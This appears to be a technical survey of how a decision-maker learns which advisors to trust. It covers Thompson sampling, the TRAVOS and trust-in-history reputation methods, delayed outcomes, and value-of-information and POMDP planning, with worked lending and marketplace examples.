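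If the prior is right, the lender does not need to raise the Beta records of advisors it rarely asks. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) prove in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that Bayesian updating needs no adjustment for how the observations were selected, provided the selection depended only on earlier observations. If newcomers' accuracies are uniform, those who get their first question wrong have an average accuracy of one third, which is the mean of Beta(1, 2). But 4% of them have an accuracy above 0.8, and the lender will be slow to find them. Denrell likewise shows that Bayesian learners are right on average over the whole population, but that in the normal case most of them end up with estimates below the prior mean when good early results lead to more sampling.

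If the lender only wants good answers, it should handle unlucky starts mainly by keeping the random draws, because they never reduce a source's chance of being chosen to zero. Nie and colleagues found that under a greedy rule with two options, the average was still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds.

A more generous prior also helps. If every newcomer starts from Beta(4, 1), as if it had already answered three questions correctly, its chance of being chosen over the proven advisor starts at 60% and falls to 4% only after three wrong answers in a row. But a useless newcomer also gets more questions. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in general terms: slower or less precise learning protects good alternatives from early rejection, but makes people more likely to persist with bad ones.

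If the lender wants accurate success rates for their own sake, for example to publish them, Nie and colleagues compare three corrections:

- The lender can put two questions to the chosen source each time, use one answer to decide whom to ask next and only the other to estimate accuracy. The estimate is then unbiased, but it uses half the answers. With the total number of observations fixed, the mean squared error was between 101% and 135% of the uncorrected error.
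- The lender can weight each answer by one over the probability that it would ask that source. This is also unbiased, but an answer from a source with a 4% chance counts about 25 times, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. In the tests, which used a mostly greedy rule, the error was 2.4 to 4 times as large.
- The lender can fit the accuracies that best explain both the answers and its own choices of whom to ask. This removed between 82% and 98% of the bias and reduced the error in every test, sometimes by more than half. However, it requires knowing the selection rule exactly and adding extra noise to it from the start, so it cannot repair old records.

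### Poor sources stay poorly measured

Thompson sampling rarely asks a source once it looks clearly worse than the best, which is usually well before its accuracy is known. If an advisor is right 5% of the time and gets its first two questions wrong, the posterior for its accuracy is Beta(1, 3), with mean 0.25. If the advisor then has a 1% chance of being asked each question, that estimate may not change for a hundred questions. The estimate is too high because the uniform prior pulls the mean up towards 0.5, whereas raw success rates are biased downward.

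Revelas and colleagues simulated this for an insurer that learns whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. They divided claims into 50 groups by a single characteristic, and the true probability of fraud fell from 50% at one end of the range to about 0.25% at the other. At each of 1,000 steps, 100 claims came in and the insurer investigated one. Thompson sampling with Beta(1, 1) priors soon learned the high fraud probabilities but estimated the low ones poorly, even after further investigations. Its estimates of the high ones also stayed fairly uncertain, because each group received only 20 investigations on average.

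Their alternative assumes that one curve links the characteristic to the probability of fraud, and picks claims at random in proportion to their estimated probability of fraud. Every investigation then improves the estimates for all claims, including those the insurer seldom investigates, and in the simulation the method learned the whole curve. A lender could similarly estimate an advisor's accuracy from the advisor's experience or training. The simulation favored this method, though, because the assumed curve had the same form as the true one.

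The random element matters even when the curve is right. In another simulation, where claims had two characteristics, an insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim chose the same kind every time. It could learn only the combined effect of the two characteristics, and its estimates of their separate effects settled on wrong values.

A lender that needs only its best advisor can tolerate poor estimates of how reliable the others are. It needs better estimates if that advisor may leave or if it wants to weight and combine several advisors' answers. It can get them by sending some questions to randomly chosen advisors and accepting some loss of accuracy on those questions.

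### When the model is wrong

A shared model reduces the number of questions needed by restricting what the lender can believe, but if the truth lies outside those restrictions, more data may not help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with two options and two theories about them, both of which may be false. Each round, the algorithm picks a theory at random according to its current probability and takes the option that is best under that theory.

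Suppose a lender has advisors A and B, whose real accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, and considers two theories about them. Under the first, the accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, so A is the better choice. Under the second, they are 0.5 and 0.7, so B is better. Each theory is correct only about the advisor it favors. Asking A therefore produces evidence for the first theory, and asking B produces evidence for the second, so whichever theory gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming case and prove that the lender ends up certain of one theory, with early luck determining which. If the lender settles on B, it gets 0.1 fewer right answers per question on average from then on, because it no longer asks A and so never learns how accurate A is.

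Now suppose the real accuracies are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. Under one theory they are 0.9 and 0.6, and under the other they are 0.7 and 0.9, so each theory is too optimistic about the advisor it recommends. Following either theory's recommendation therefore produces evidence against that theory. In this self-defeating case, the lender never settles on one advisor. In the long run it asks A about two thirds of the time and B one third, because that split makes the evidence from the two advisors cancel out. Compared with always asking A, the lender loses about 33 right answers per 1,000 questions, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of questions rather than to its logarithm.

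If one theory fits better whichever advisor the lender asks, the lender ends up believing that theory. Dai and colleagues give the example of a firm that doesn't know the level of demand and is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If it overestimates the reaction, it may settle permanently on one price, possibly the wrong one. If it underestimates the reaction, it can switch between a high and a low price indefinitely, even though demand never changes.

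Occasional random questions may not be enough to correct a mistaken theory. In the self-confirming example, suppose the lender has settled on the theory that recommends B but still puts 5% of its questions to A. Each answer from A is strong evidence against the theory, but the many answers from B outweigh it, and the lender would have to put more than 10% of its questions to A to change its mind. The lender can learn more from the raw counts. After 400 questions, A would have answered about 20 and got about 16 right. If A's accuracy were 0.5, as the theory predicts, the chance of at least 16 correct answers would be 0.6%. So the lender should check each advisor's record against the theory's predictions, as well as comparing the two theories with each other.

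Separate Beta records avoid both problems because they allow every combination of accuracies. They can still be wrong, for example when A is better on car loans and B on mortgages. A lender with one record per advisor will then send nearly every loan to whoever is better overall. Keeping a record for each advisor on each type of loan fixes that, but leaves fewer answers in each record.

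## TRAVOS and trust in history: scoring advisors after the outcome is known

So far the lender could check an advisor's answer directly. But advisors often report on somebody else, such as a broker who brings in borrowers. The lender can't check such a report until it has dealt with the broker, and even then a single dealing is weak evidence, since a broker who is reliable 90% of the time still fails sometimes. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a method for this case, set in a market of software agents that buy services from one another. A buyer that hardly knows a supplier can ask other agents, its advisors, how their dealings with that supplier went.

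### From a report to usable evidence

The buyer starts with its own Beta record of the supplier and uses it to compute its confidence, the posterior probability that the supplier's true reliability lies within some margin of the mean. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the buyer has had three good dealings and no bad ones. The posterior is Beta(4, 1), with mean 0.8, and the probability that the reliability is above 0.6 is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. A buyer who requires 0.95 will ask for reports. With eight good dealings and no bad ones, the confidence would have been 0.96, and the buyer would have relied on its own record.

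An advisor's report consists of two numbers, its good and bad dealings with the supplier. If all advisors were truthful and the supplier treated everyone alike, the buyer could simply add these counts to its own. TRAVOS instead looks at what happened after similar reports from the same advisor:

1. Turn the report into a Beta distribution, starting from Beta(1, 1), and find which of five equal bins (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) contains its mean.
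2. Take all the buyer's past dealings that followed a report from this advisor in the same bin, whichever supplier they concerned. Count the good and bad outcomes and form a second Beta distribution from them.
3. Compute the share of this second distribution that lies inside the bin. This is the estimated probability ρ that the present report is accurate.
4. Pull the report towards the uniform distribution, which has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. The new mean is M = 0.5 + ρ · (old mean − 0.5), and the new standard deviation is S = 0.289 + ρ · (old standard deviation − 0.289).
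5. Find the Beta distribution with mean M and standard deviation S, subtract the prior's 1 from each parameter, and add what is left to the buyer's record.

For step 5, the parameters are

α = M²(1 − M)/S² − M and β = M(1 − M)²/S² − (1 − M).

Adjusting the standard deviation instead of the counts protects the buyer from advisors who invent evidence. If ρ is 0.9, a report of 4 good and 4 bad dealings keeps 78% of its weight, while a report of 4,999 good and 4,999 bad keeps about 2%. A report that large counts in full only if the advisor's ρ is very close to 1.

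### A slandered supplier

Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, works through an example in which a buyer needs web content. Supplier A has served the buyer well all three times, so the buyer's trust in A is 0.80, but its confidence in that value is only 0.87. Supplier B has 18 good dealings and 11 bad ones, which give a trust of 0.61 and a confidence of 0.98. The buyer therefore asks three advisors about A, one of which is secretly A's competitor.

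| Advisor | Report on A | Outcomes after similar reports | ρ | Evidence added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitor | 15 good, 46 bad | 11 good, 4 bad | 0.005 | 0.01 good, 0.01 bad |
| Second advisor | 4 good, 1 bad | 22 good, 10 bad | 0.78 | 2.52 good, 0.76 bad |
| Third advisor | 3 good, 0 bad | 18 good, 8 bad | 0.74 | 2.06 good, 0.18 bad |

If the buyer added up the raw reports, its trust in A would be 23/71, or 0.32, and it would choose B. The competitor's report has a mean of 0.25, but when its earlier reports were between 0.2 and 0.4, 11 of 15 dealings went well. TRAVOS therefore gives the report almost no weight, and trust in A is 0.74. Teacy's two figures leave out the buyer's own three good dealings. Including them raises trust in A to 0.35 with the raw reports and 0.82 with TRAVOS, which doesn't change the choice in either case.

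The buyer could tell that the competitor's reports were false only because it had bought from suppliers the competitor had criticized. If the buyer had believed those reports and avoided the suppliers, it would have had no outcomes to check the reports against. TRAVOS picks the supplier with the highest expected value and makes no random draws, so if the buyer believes a false report that a supplier is bad, that report may never be tested.

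The confidence threshold also applies to each supplier's estimate separately, so a buyer can meet it with little evidence about which supplier is better. In the same example, the buyer is choosing a telephone service from two good candidates, one with 17 good and 5 bad past dealings and the other with 18 good and 5 bad. Its confidence in each estimate is 0.98, so it chooses the second without consulting anyone. But the means are 0.75 and 0.76, and the chance that the second supplier is better is only about 53%. The threshold also doesn't account for the value of the decision or the resources needed to consult advisors.

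### TRAVOS against the Beta reputation system

Teacy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 20 advisors and 101 suppliers, whose reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Honest advisors reported their true counts, noisy ones added random error, and liars reported one minus their estimate, so 0.9 became 0.1. The buyer had never dealt with the suppliers it was judging. They compared the method with the Beta reputation system, combined with a later filter that discards reports far from the average. They measured the mean gap between trust and true reliability over 50 independent runs. Always guessing 0.5 would give a gap of about 0.25.

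In markets with liars, TRAVOS's error was never larger than the rival's. It also fell as the buyer gained more outcomes to score each advisor by, up to 200 each, while the rival's error stayed the same because its filter doesn't use outcomes. Both methods did better than guessing even when half the advisors lied. The rival had a small advantage only when every advisor was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten outcomes per advisor. Teacy and colleagues think this is because the noise averaged out to zero, so discarding outliers worked well.

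When all 20 advisors lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5, though TRAVOS had smaller errors. TRAVOS did badly because it gives some weight to advisors with no track record. An advisor with no past reports in a bin starts with ρ = 0.2, because a fifth of the uniform distribution lies in that bin. This weight is low for one advisor, but the combined effect of many can be large. If a supplier is reliable 90% of the time and 20 unknown advisors each report 9 good dealings and 89 bad ones, the buyer's trust in the supplier is 0.31.

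A second experiment added the buyer's own dealings with the suppliers and fixed the number of outcomes per advisor at ten. When half the advisors lied, combining their reports with the buyer's experience was for a while worse than using experience alone, but this didn't happen with 20 outcomes per advisor. So a buyer who has just met its advisors may do better to ignore them if it suspects many are dishonest.

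TRAVOS has another weakness because of how it pools outcomes, which these experiments did not target. Suppose half the suppliers always deliver and half never do, and an advisor reports 5 good and 5 bad dealings for every one of them. Half of the dealings that follow go well, which fits the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. After 200 outcomes the advisor's ρ is above 0.99, although its reports don't help anyone choose between suppliers.

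Teacy calls the adjustment a heuristic. His thesis replaces it with a full Bayesian model, TRAVOS-C, which treats an advisor's errors as noise added to what the advisor observed. TRAVOS-C can use reports from an advisor who is consistently wrong in the same direction, which TRAVOS would discard. It also detects when several advisors tend to say the same thing, so the buyer doesn't have to treat their reports as independent evidence.

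### Scoring a report by its distance from the truth

Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, object that TRAVOS requires someone to choose the number of bins, and that its accuracy score, ρ, behaves badly when there is a lot of evidence. If an advisor says 79% about suppliers who deliver 81% of the time, its ρ falls from around 0.4 after 100 outcomes to below 0.01 after 10,000, because the evidence shows more and more clearly that the true rate lies just across the border between two bins.

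Their own score has no bins. Suppose an advisor reports r good and s bad dealings, and the buyer later finds that the supplier delivers a share a of the time. The error of the report is

e = √[(a − mean)² + variance],

where the mean and variance are those of Beta(r + 1, s + 1). This is the typical distance between the reliabilities that the report allows for and the one the buyer observed. The accuracy is q = 1 − e.

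The buyer then counts the report as partly right and partly wrong, adding c · c′ · q to the advisor's count of right answers and c · c′ · (1 − q) to the count of wrong ones. Here c is the certainty of the buyer's own record of the supplier and c′ is the certainty of the report. Certainty is half the area between the posterior density and the uniform density. It is 0 with no evidence, 0.25 after one bad dealing and close to 1 after a hundred, so an advisor who reports little evidence gains or loses little. For a fixed number of dealings, certainty is lowest when half went well and half badly.

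For example, an advisor reports 19 good and 6 bad dealings with a supplier, and the buyer's own record of that supplier reaches 800 good and 200 bad. The accuracy is 0.90, and the advisor's record grows by 0.53 right and 0.06 wrong. An earlier method by the same researchers, which compared likelihoods, would have added 0.06 right and 0.58 wrong, a heavy penalty for an estimate of 76% when the true rate was 80%.

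In one simulation, a supplier delivered 90% of the time and two advisors reported on it. One of them turned dishonest halfway through. The buyer's estimate of the delivery rate fell from 0.90 to 0.71, then recovered to 0.88 in about five steps. The buyer's trust in the dishonest advisor dropped from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten steps. In the companion simulations each step covered 50 dealings with the supplier, so if the same was true here, the recovery took around 250 dealings.

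Wang and colleagues report that their method lowers trust in an advisor who exaggerates the amount of its evidence, for instance by reporting 4 good dealings and 1 bad as 40 and 10. But the published formula raises trust in that advisor when the reported proportion is right. If the supplier really delivers 80% of the time, the accuracy is 0.82 for the honest report and 0.94 for the inflated one, which also has greater certainty.

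### Treating the past as one more advisor

Scoring advisors this way still requires somebody to choose a fixed forgetting factor. For suppliers, Wang and colleagues avoid this choice with an idea they call trust in history. The buyer treats its own old record of a supplier as if it were a report from an advisor, and scores it against the supplier's latest behaviour. The share of right answers in that score becomes the forgetting factor. Trust in history rises when the supplier behaves as before, so the buyer keeps more of the old record, and it falls when the supplier's behaviour changes, so the old record fades faster.

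Suppose the old record is 40 good and 10 bad dealings, and the latest 50 dealings split 25 to 25. Wang and colleagues start trust in history at 0.9 right and 0.1 wrong. Their formula gives the old record an accuracy of 0.69 in predicting the new dealings, and the update sets the forgetting factor to about 0.83. The buyer's estimate becomes 0.64, almost the same as the 0.65 it would be with no forgetting. The two are close because the formula treats an error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 as mostly right, even though a drop from 80% to 50% is a large change for a supplier.

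The simulations compared trust in history with every fixed amount of forgetting from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, for six kinds of supplier. Trust in history predicted better than all of them when the supplier was good at 90% of the steps and bad at the rest. When the supplier's quality drifted or turned bad halfway through, fixed settings that forgot most of the past predicted better. When quality switched back and forth every two steps, every method had an error of about 0.5, but the buyer's certainty stayed low, a sign that the supplier was unpredictable.

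Wang and colleagues also tried the method on the ratings of five Amazon Marketplace sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. They rescaled one to five stars to a range from 0 to 1 and predicted each rating from those before it. The average error was 0.34 with trust in history and 0.35 with the best fixed factor, 0.82. One star is 0.25 on this scale, so both methods missed by about 1.4 stars, and the difference between them is 0.04 stars. With only five sellers, such a small difference is no evidence that trust in history is more accurate. The result does support the claim that a buyer can match the best fixed factor without knowing it in advance. The researchers could identify 0.82 only by trying all the factors on the same data.

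### What a late outcome does to the record

All these methods update an advisor's record some time after the advisor gives advice. If the advisor's accuracy is fixed and the method doesn't discount old outcomes, the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, so a delay affects only the choices the lender makes before the outcomes arrive.

Suppose an advisor has given eight right answers and two wrong ones, and both failures are discovered a year late. Until then the advisor's record is Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.90 instead of 0.75. If the other advisor's record is Beta(81, 21), with a mean of 0.79, a greedy lender will prefer the first advisor for that year, even though the second has the higher mean once the failures are counted.

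When a record includes other people's reports, a late outcome can also change how much an old report should count. A buyer that stores each report separately can then recompute ρ and rebuild its trust in the supplier. If it had taken at face value the 46 bad dealings the competitor reported and stored only the total, it couldn't remove them.

With forgetting, the order in which outcomes arrive affects the estimate. Suppose the forgetting factor is 0.9 and an advisor gives one wrong answer followed by ten right ones. If the outcomes arrive in order, the wrong answer's weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, by the end and the mean is 0.85. If the wrong answer is discovered last, it enters with full weight and the mean is 0.77. The lender can avoid this by storing the date of each answer. An outcome that arrives k answers late then enters with weight 0.9ᵏ and the other counts stay unchanged, which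 gives the same result as if it had arrived on time.

If the evidence is dated correctly and every outcome takes d answers to arrive, the total evidence can't exceed λᵈ/(1 − λ), where λ is the forgetting factor. For λ = 0.9 and a delay of 20 answers, the limit is 1.2 answers' worth of evidence, so the lender's trust rests mostly on its prior. A lender whose outcomes arrive slowly therefore has to forget slowly, even if its advisors change, or it will have almost no evidence about them.

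### Thompson sampling while outcomes are pending

A late outcome also changes whom the lender asks in the meantime. If no outcome arrives during the next 200 questions, the newcomer with the record Beta(1, 1) keeps its 0.21 chance of being asked instead of the proven advisor with Beta(81, 21). It gets about 41 of the questions, and the lender can expect about 12 fewer right answers than if it asked only the proven advisor. With immediate outcomes, the lender would have mostly stopped asking a poor newcomer much sooner. But the delay helps a good newcomer, because the lender judges it on dozens of answers, and one unlucky first answer can't cut its chance of being asked to 4%.

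Wu and Wager bound the total cost of such delays for ordinary Thompson sampling with Beta(1, 1) priors. For each option, choose any share q of its outcomes, and let d(q) be the wait within which an outcome arrives with probability q. For fixed gaps between the options, regret over T questions grows no faster than the sum over the options of

ln T / q + d(q).

If all outcomes take exactly d questions to arrive, q can be 1, and the delay adds at most an amount proportional to d to the regret, however long the lender continues. With two advisors who are right 80% and 70% of the time, a lender who splits 250 questions evenly while it waits gets an average of 12.5 fewer right answers than if it had asked only the better advisor. This loss occurs only once. The bound also covers outcomes that never arrive. If the lender eventually learns the result of only 40% of its loans, it can set q to 0.4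 or less and the wait is still finite. Because the constants in the proof are large, the formula describes how regret grows but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size.

One simulation had 20 options with success rates between 0.25 and 0.75, a delay of 250 rounds, and 20,000 rounds in total. Thompson sampling's regret levelled off long before that of two rival methods. In another simulation, the average delay was about 100 rounds, and Thompson sampling had much lower regret even though one rival method was given the exact distribution of delays. Thompson sampling also did slightly better when outcomes arrived either immediately or never, with nearly 90% of the results for the best option missing.

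*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to a system that chooses among classifiers for both accuracy and fairness. Evidence about fairness arrives immediately, but evidence about accuracy arrives only with the correct labels. The bound holds whatever the gaps between the classifiers. Its main accuracy term is proportional to √(N · T · ln T / q) for N classifiers, where q is now the smallest of the chosen shares. Lowering q from 1 to one half therefore makes that term about 41% larger. The waits d(q) again enter the bound as a sum. A further term covers the regret that accumulates when draws that underestimate the best classifier keep the system from choosing it while labels are outstanding.

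Both analyses assume that the delay is independent of the outcome, which is not true of loans. Suppose an advisor recommends 100 loans, of which 20 default within a year and 80 are fully repaid after three years. At the end of the first year, the lender has seen 20 failures and no successes. The advisor's record is Beta(1, 21), with a mean of 0.05, so Thompson sampling will hardly ever choose that advisor. Two years later the record would be Beta(81, 21). Wu and Wager found some settings of this kind in which the unmodified algorithm had large regret, and left the remedy to future work. A lender who knows how long its loans run can wait until each loan is three years old before counting it, whether it was repaid or defaulted. Every outcome then has the same delay and the bound applies again, but the lender ignores early defaults for up to three years.

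## Planning when to ask: advisor selection as a sequential decision

Thompson sampling explores without calculating an answer's value or comparing that value with the advisor's fee. A lender can do both, but the computation soon becomes very large.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from having an answer. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) traces the idea to Howard's work in 1966. Subtracting a penalty for asking gives the net value. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on AI agents that can ask their users questions, has the agent ask the question with the highest net value and stop when no question has a positive net value.

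Suppose the lender is already 95% sure that the loan, which earns $90 or loses $1,000, will be repaid. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will say "no" with probability 0.23. That "no" lowers the chance of repayment to 83%, below the 92% the loan needs, so the lender declines and avoids an average loss of about $100. The advisor's answer is therefore worth 0.23 × $100, or about $23. If the advisor is right only 60% of the time, a "no" leaves the chance of repayment at 93%, so the lender makes the loan anyway and the answer is worth nothing.

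The same calculation applies to learning about the advisors. Suppose the lender must choose one advisor for the next 100 questions, and each right answer is worth $10. The established advisor has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its record is Beta(71, 31). The newer advisor has given one answer, which was right, so its record is Beta(2, 1). Before choosing, the lender can ask one of them a single test question and check the answer.

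| Advisor tested | Test answer | That advisor's mean | The other's mean | Lender chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | right | 0.699 | 0.667 | established |
| Established | wrong | 0.689 | 0.667 | established |
| Newer | right | 0.750 | 0.696 | newer |
| Newer | wrong | 0.500 | 0.696 | established |

Testing the established advisor is a waste of money, because the lender will choose that advisor whatever the result. The newer advisor passes the test with probability 2/3, and the lender then gains 0.054 right answers per question by switching to it. Over 100 questions the test is worth 2/3 × 0.054 × 100 × $10, or about $36, and the lender should pay for the test if it costs less.

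### Planning several questions ahead

Valuing questions one at a time can make a lender miss a worthwhile plan. Suppose two advisors are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors. A single "no" would not stop the loan, so each question alone is worth nothing, and a lender who looks only one question ahead would never ask. But two "no"s lower the chance of repayment to 89%, and then the lender should decline. The best plan is to ask one advisor, and to ask the other only after a "no". This takes 1.41 questions on average and improves the result by $4.32, so it pays whenever an answer costs less than about $3.06.

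One remedy is to value whole batches of information. Reches, Hendrix and colleagues did this in their 2008 paper, *Efficiently Determining the Appropriate Mix of Personal Interaction and Reputation Information*, for an agent choosing a long-term partner, with a Beta distribution over each candidate's competence. For each possible batch, they multiply the probability that it changes the choice by the gain from changing, average over the Beta distributions and subtract the cost. They tried the method on survey data about restaurants. An employer had to choose one of two restaurants to supply 200 meals, and pay again for any employee who ate elsewhere. The average cost was $1,607 with their method, $1,653 with a rule that bought a fixed amount of information and $1,794 with no extra information. But a lender who buys a batch of two answers must ask both questions even if the first advisor says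 "yes". In the example above, that batch would be worth buying only if each answer cost less than $2.16.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for plans that depend on the answers. It has three main parts:

- The states describe everything that matters, including what the lender can't see, such as whether the borrower will repay and how reliable each advisor is.
- The actions are asking a particular advisor, lending and declining. Each has a reward or a cost.
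- The observations are the answers, with a probability for each answer in each state.

The lender holds a belief, which is a probability for every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer. The value of a belief b is then

V(b) = the maximum over actions of [expected immediate reward + γ · expected V(next belief)],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Asking has a negative immediate reward, the fee. It comes out as the best action only if the beliefs that the answer could produce are worth enough more, on average, to cover that fee. The formula therefore takes the value of information into account without a separate term for it.

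### Asking about sellers, and about other advisors

*The Advisor-POMDP* (2005), by Regan, Cohen and Poupart, applied this model to a buyer in an online market. They thought earlier reputation systems, including the Beta reputation system, had left out how a buyer should collect reports and when it should stop and buy. In their model, the hidden state is each seller's probability of satisfying the buyer, and at each step the buyer can either pay an advisor a small fee for a report or buy from a seller.

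In Regan and colleagues' example, each of two sellers can have a reputation of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the buyer starts with all nine combinations equally likely. One advisor reports 0.5 for the first seller, from 12 transactions, and 0.9 for the second, from 20. This raises the probability of that combination to 42%. A similar report from another advisor raises it to 79%, and the buyer chooses the second seller. These printed figures are lower than the paper's own formula gives. The formula would put the combination at over 98% after the first report, so the buyer might not need the second. The example also takes the advisors' reports at face value. The paper includes no experiments and leaves the computation of actual plans to future work.

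*A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2014) added the advisors' trustworthiness to the hidden state. In its SALE POMDP, an advisor can be trustworthy, adversarial or random, and the buyer can ask an advisor about a seller or about another advisor. A trustworthy advisor gives the correct opinion 90% of the time, an adversarial one 20% and a random one 50%.

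One sample plan shows how little such references can prove. A buyer faces one seller and two advisors, and each advisor is equally likely to be trustworthy or adversarial. The buyer asks the first advisor about the second, then asks the second about the first three times. If all four answers are favorable, the probability that both advisors are trustworthy rises from 25% to about 60%, but the probability that both are adversarial also rises, to about 40%, because two liars usually vouch for each other. The buyer then asks about the seller, hears "good" and buys, with only a 63% chance that the seller is good. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the model treats each repeated answer as new information, while a real advisor would probably just repeat itself.

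Irissappane and colleagues tested SALE in a modified Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulated market where agents appraise paintings for clients and buy opinions from one another. A correct appraisal earned 100, while an opinion cost 10 if it was about a painting and 1 if it was about another advisor. With two adversarial advisors in a mostly trustworthy market, TRAVOS judged every painting correctly over ten rounds. SALE's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, but it earned significantly more than TRAVOS because it bought fewer opinions. SALE also earned the most when most advisors were adversarial, and in a further test it did so under all five combinations of prices. The Advisor-POMDP also bought few opinions, but it was right only about 60% of the time in the mostly trustworthy market because it believed every advisor.

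TRAVOS and the other trust models in the comparison asked all the advisors. The results therefore show that a buyer should limit its questions, but not that it needs a POMDP to do so. A simple rule, such as stopping when two advisors agree, might have achieved much of the improvement. SALE also plans only one purchase at a time. It carries its beliefs over to the next purchase, but when deciding whether to ask an advisor, it ignores how the answer might help with later purchases. That later benefit is the main reason for exploring in the bandit problem.

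The computation grows quickly. With one seller and five advisors there are 25 possible questions, each with two possible answers, so five rounds of questions could go in more than 300 million ways. Irissappane and colleagues used a solver that exploits the structure of the problem, but it still took 9.6 seconds with two advisors and 3,170 seconds (53 minutes) with ten.

For larger markets, *A Scalable Framework to Choose Sellers in E-Marketplaces Using POMDPs* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2016) splits the problem into many small overlapping subproblems, usually with one seller and four advisors each, and combines their solutions by voting to choose the next action. Since the subproblems all have the same form, the program has to solve only one, which took 22 seconds. With 100 agents and slightly larger subproblems, the method earned an average of 72 per purchase. The full SALE POMDP,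 which could handle only markets of up to ten agents, never earned more than 65. A general-purpose planner that simulates possible futures lost money even with six agents.

### Rewarding a choice for what it might reveal

*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) gives the exact solution for an agent that deals repeatedly with the same providers. The solution includes the benefit of using what the agent learns from each interaction in later ones, but it is generally impossible to compute. The paper's approximation replaces this benefit with the expected value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain, on average, if a choice revealed the chosen providers' true quality.

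The agent draws possible qualities for the providers from its current beliefs. For each draw, it checks whether it would change its choice if it knew those qualities were the true ones, either because another option is better than the current favorite or because the favorite is worse than the runner-up. It averages the gain over all draws, adds this to the option's expected immediate reward as a bonus, and takes the option with the highest total. Like Thompson sampling, the method draws from the posterior, but it averages over many draws instead of acting on one.

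The newcomer has a Beta(1, 1) prior, and the proven advisor has a mean accuracy of 0.794. If the lender could learn the newcomer's accuracy exactly, it would switch only if that accuracy was above 0.794, and the average gain would be 0.206²/2, or about 0.021 right answers per later question. Asking the newcomer once instead of the proven advisor loses an average of 0.294 right answers. So if one question revealed the newcomer's exact accuracy, trying the newcomer would be worthwhile with 14 or more questions to follow.

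A single answer reveals much less than that. Suppose the lender tries the newcomer and goes back to the proven advisor for good at the first wrong answer. With n questions left, this plan gains

0.206 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + 1/(n + 1) − 1

right answers on average, which is positive only when n is at least 67. A plan that forgives an occasional mistake after a good run would break even sooner. Perfect information makes exploration look too attractive here, but Teacy and colleagues' formula counts the gain for one round only, which pulls the other way. With a bonus of 0.021, the newcomer's total would be 0.52, and the lender would never ask it.

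They tested the method in the original ART game, where agents estimate the price of each painting and the more accurate ones win more clients. The errors are numerical, so the agent's beliefs are gamma distributions over each competitor's precision instead of Beta distributions over its accuracy. The opponents were all the finalists from the 2006 and 2007 international competitions. The market also contained 40 agents that only sold opinions: 15 very inaccurate, 20 mediocre and 5 excellent.

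After 100 rounds, the new agent had earned more than 1.6 times as much as any other, including the program that had won both competitions. An otherwise identical agent without the bonus came next to last among the eleven, which is good evidence that exploration produced the advantage. However, Teacy and colleagues had designed this market so that excellent sellers were valuable and hard to find. When half of the better sellers were excellent, the new agent did about as well as the previous winner, and its lead grew as excellent sellers became rarer.

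The agent also had to choose a set of sellers to consult, and 60 sellers can form 2⁶⁰ sets. It therefore ranked the sellers individually and considered only the sets containing the best one, the best two, and so on. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of opponents. Teacy and colleagues estimate that looking even one step ahead with 60 opponents would have taken about three times as long as the competition allowed.

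### A suggester of unknown quality

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) adds an advisor's reliability to the beliefs of an agent with a longer task, such as chasing a target around a grid. The advisor, called a suggester, recommends the agent's next move. Its reliability is a number λ, and it recommends each move with probability proportional to e^(λQ), where Q is the move's value. If three moves are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time, and one with λ = 1 recommends the best move 67% of the time. The agent considers five possible values of λ, from 0 to 10, and updates their probabilities after every suggestion.

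The agent can also use a turn to ask for a suggestion. In the chase, asking means standing still while the target moves. The table gives the average number of requests and the average reward per chase, where less negative is better.

| Agent | Requests, random suggester | Reward | Requests, best suggester | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 0 | −10.8 | 0 | −10.8 |
| Assumes a good suggester (λ = 5) | 21.6 | −15.0 | 3.2 | −7.1 |
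| Learns λ, assumes it is fixed | 0.3 | −11.3 | 3.0 | −7.1 |
| Learns λ, assumes it can change | 5.8 | −12.6 | 2.8 | −7.2 |

The agent that learns a fixed λ soon stops asking a random suggester, but loses about half a point per chase while learning to do so. With a good suggester, it does as well as an agent that assumed good advice from the start. The agent in the last row assumes a 5% chance at every step that the suggester's reliability will change. Without new suggestions, its belief returns almost to uniform in about 33 steps, roughly the length of a chase, so it keeps testing a suggester that never improves. A forgetting factor has the same drawback for a lender whose advisors don't change. When reliability did change during the experiments, this agent adapted faster.

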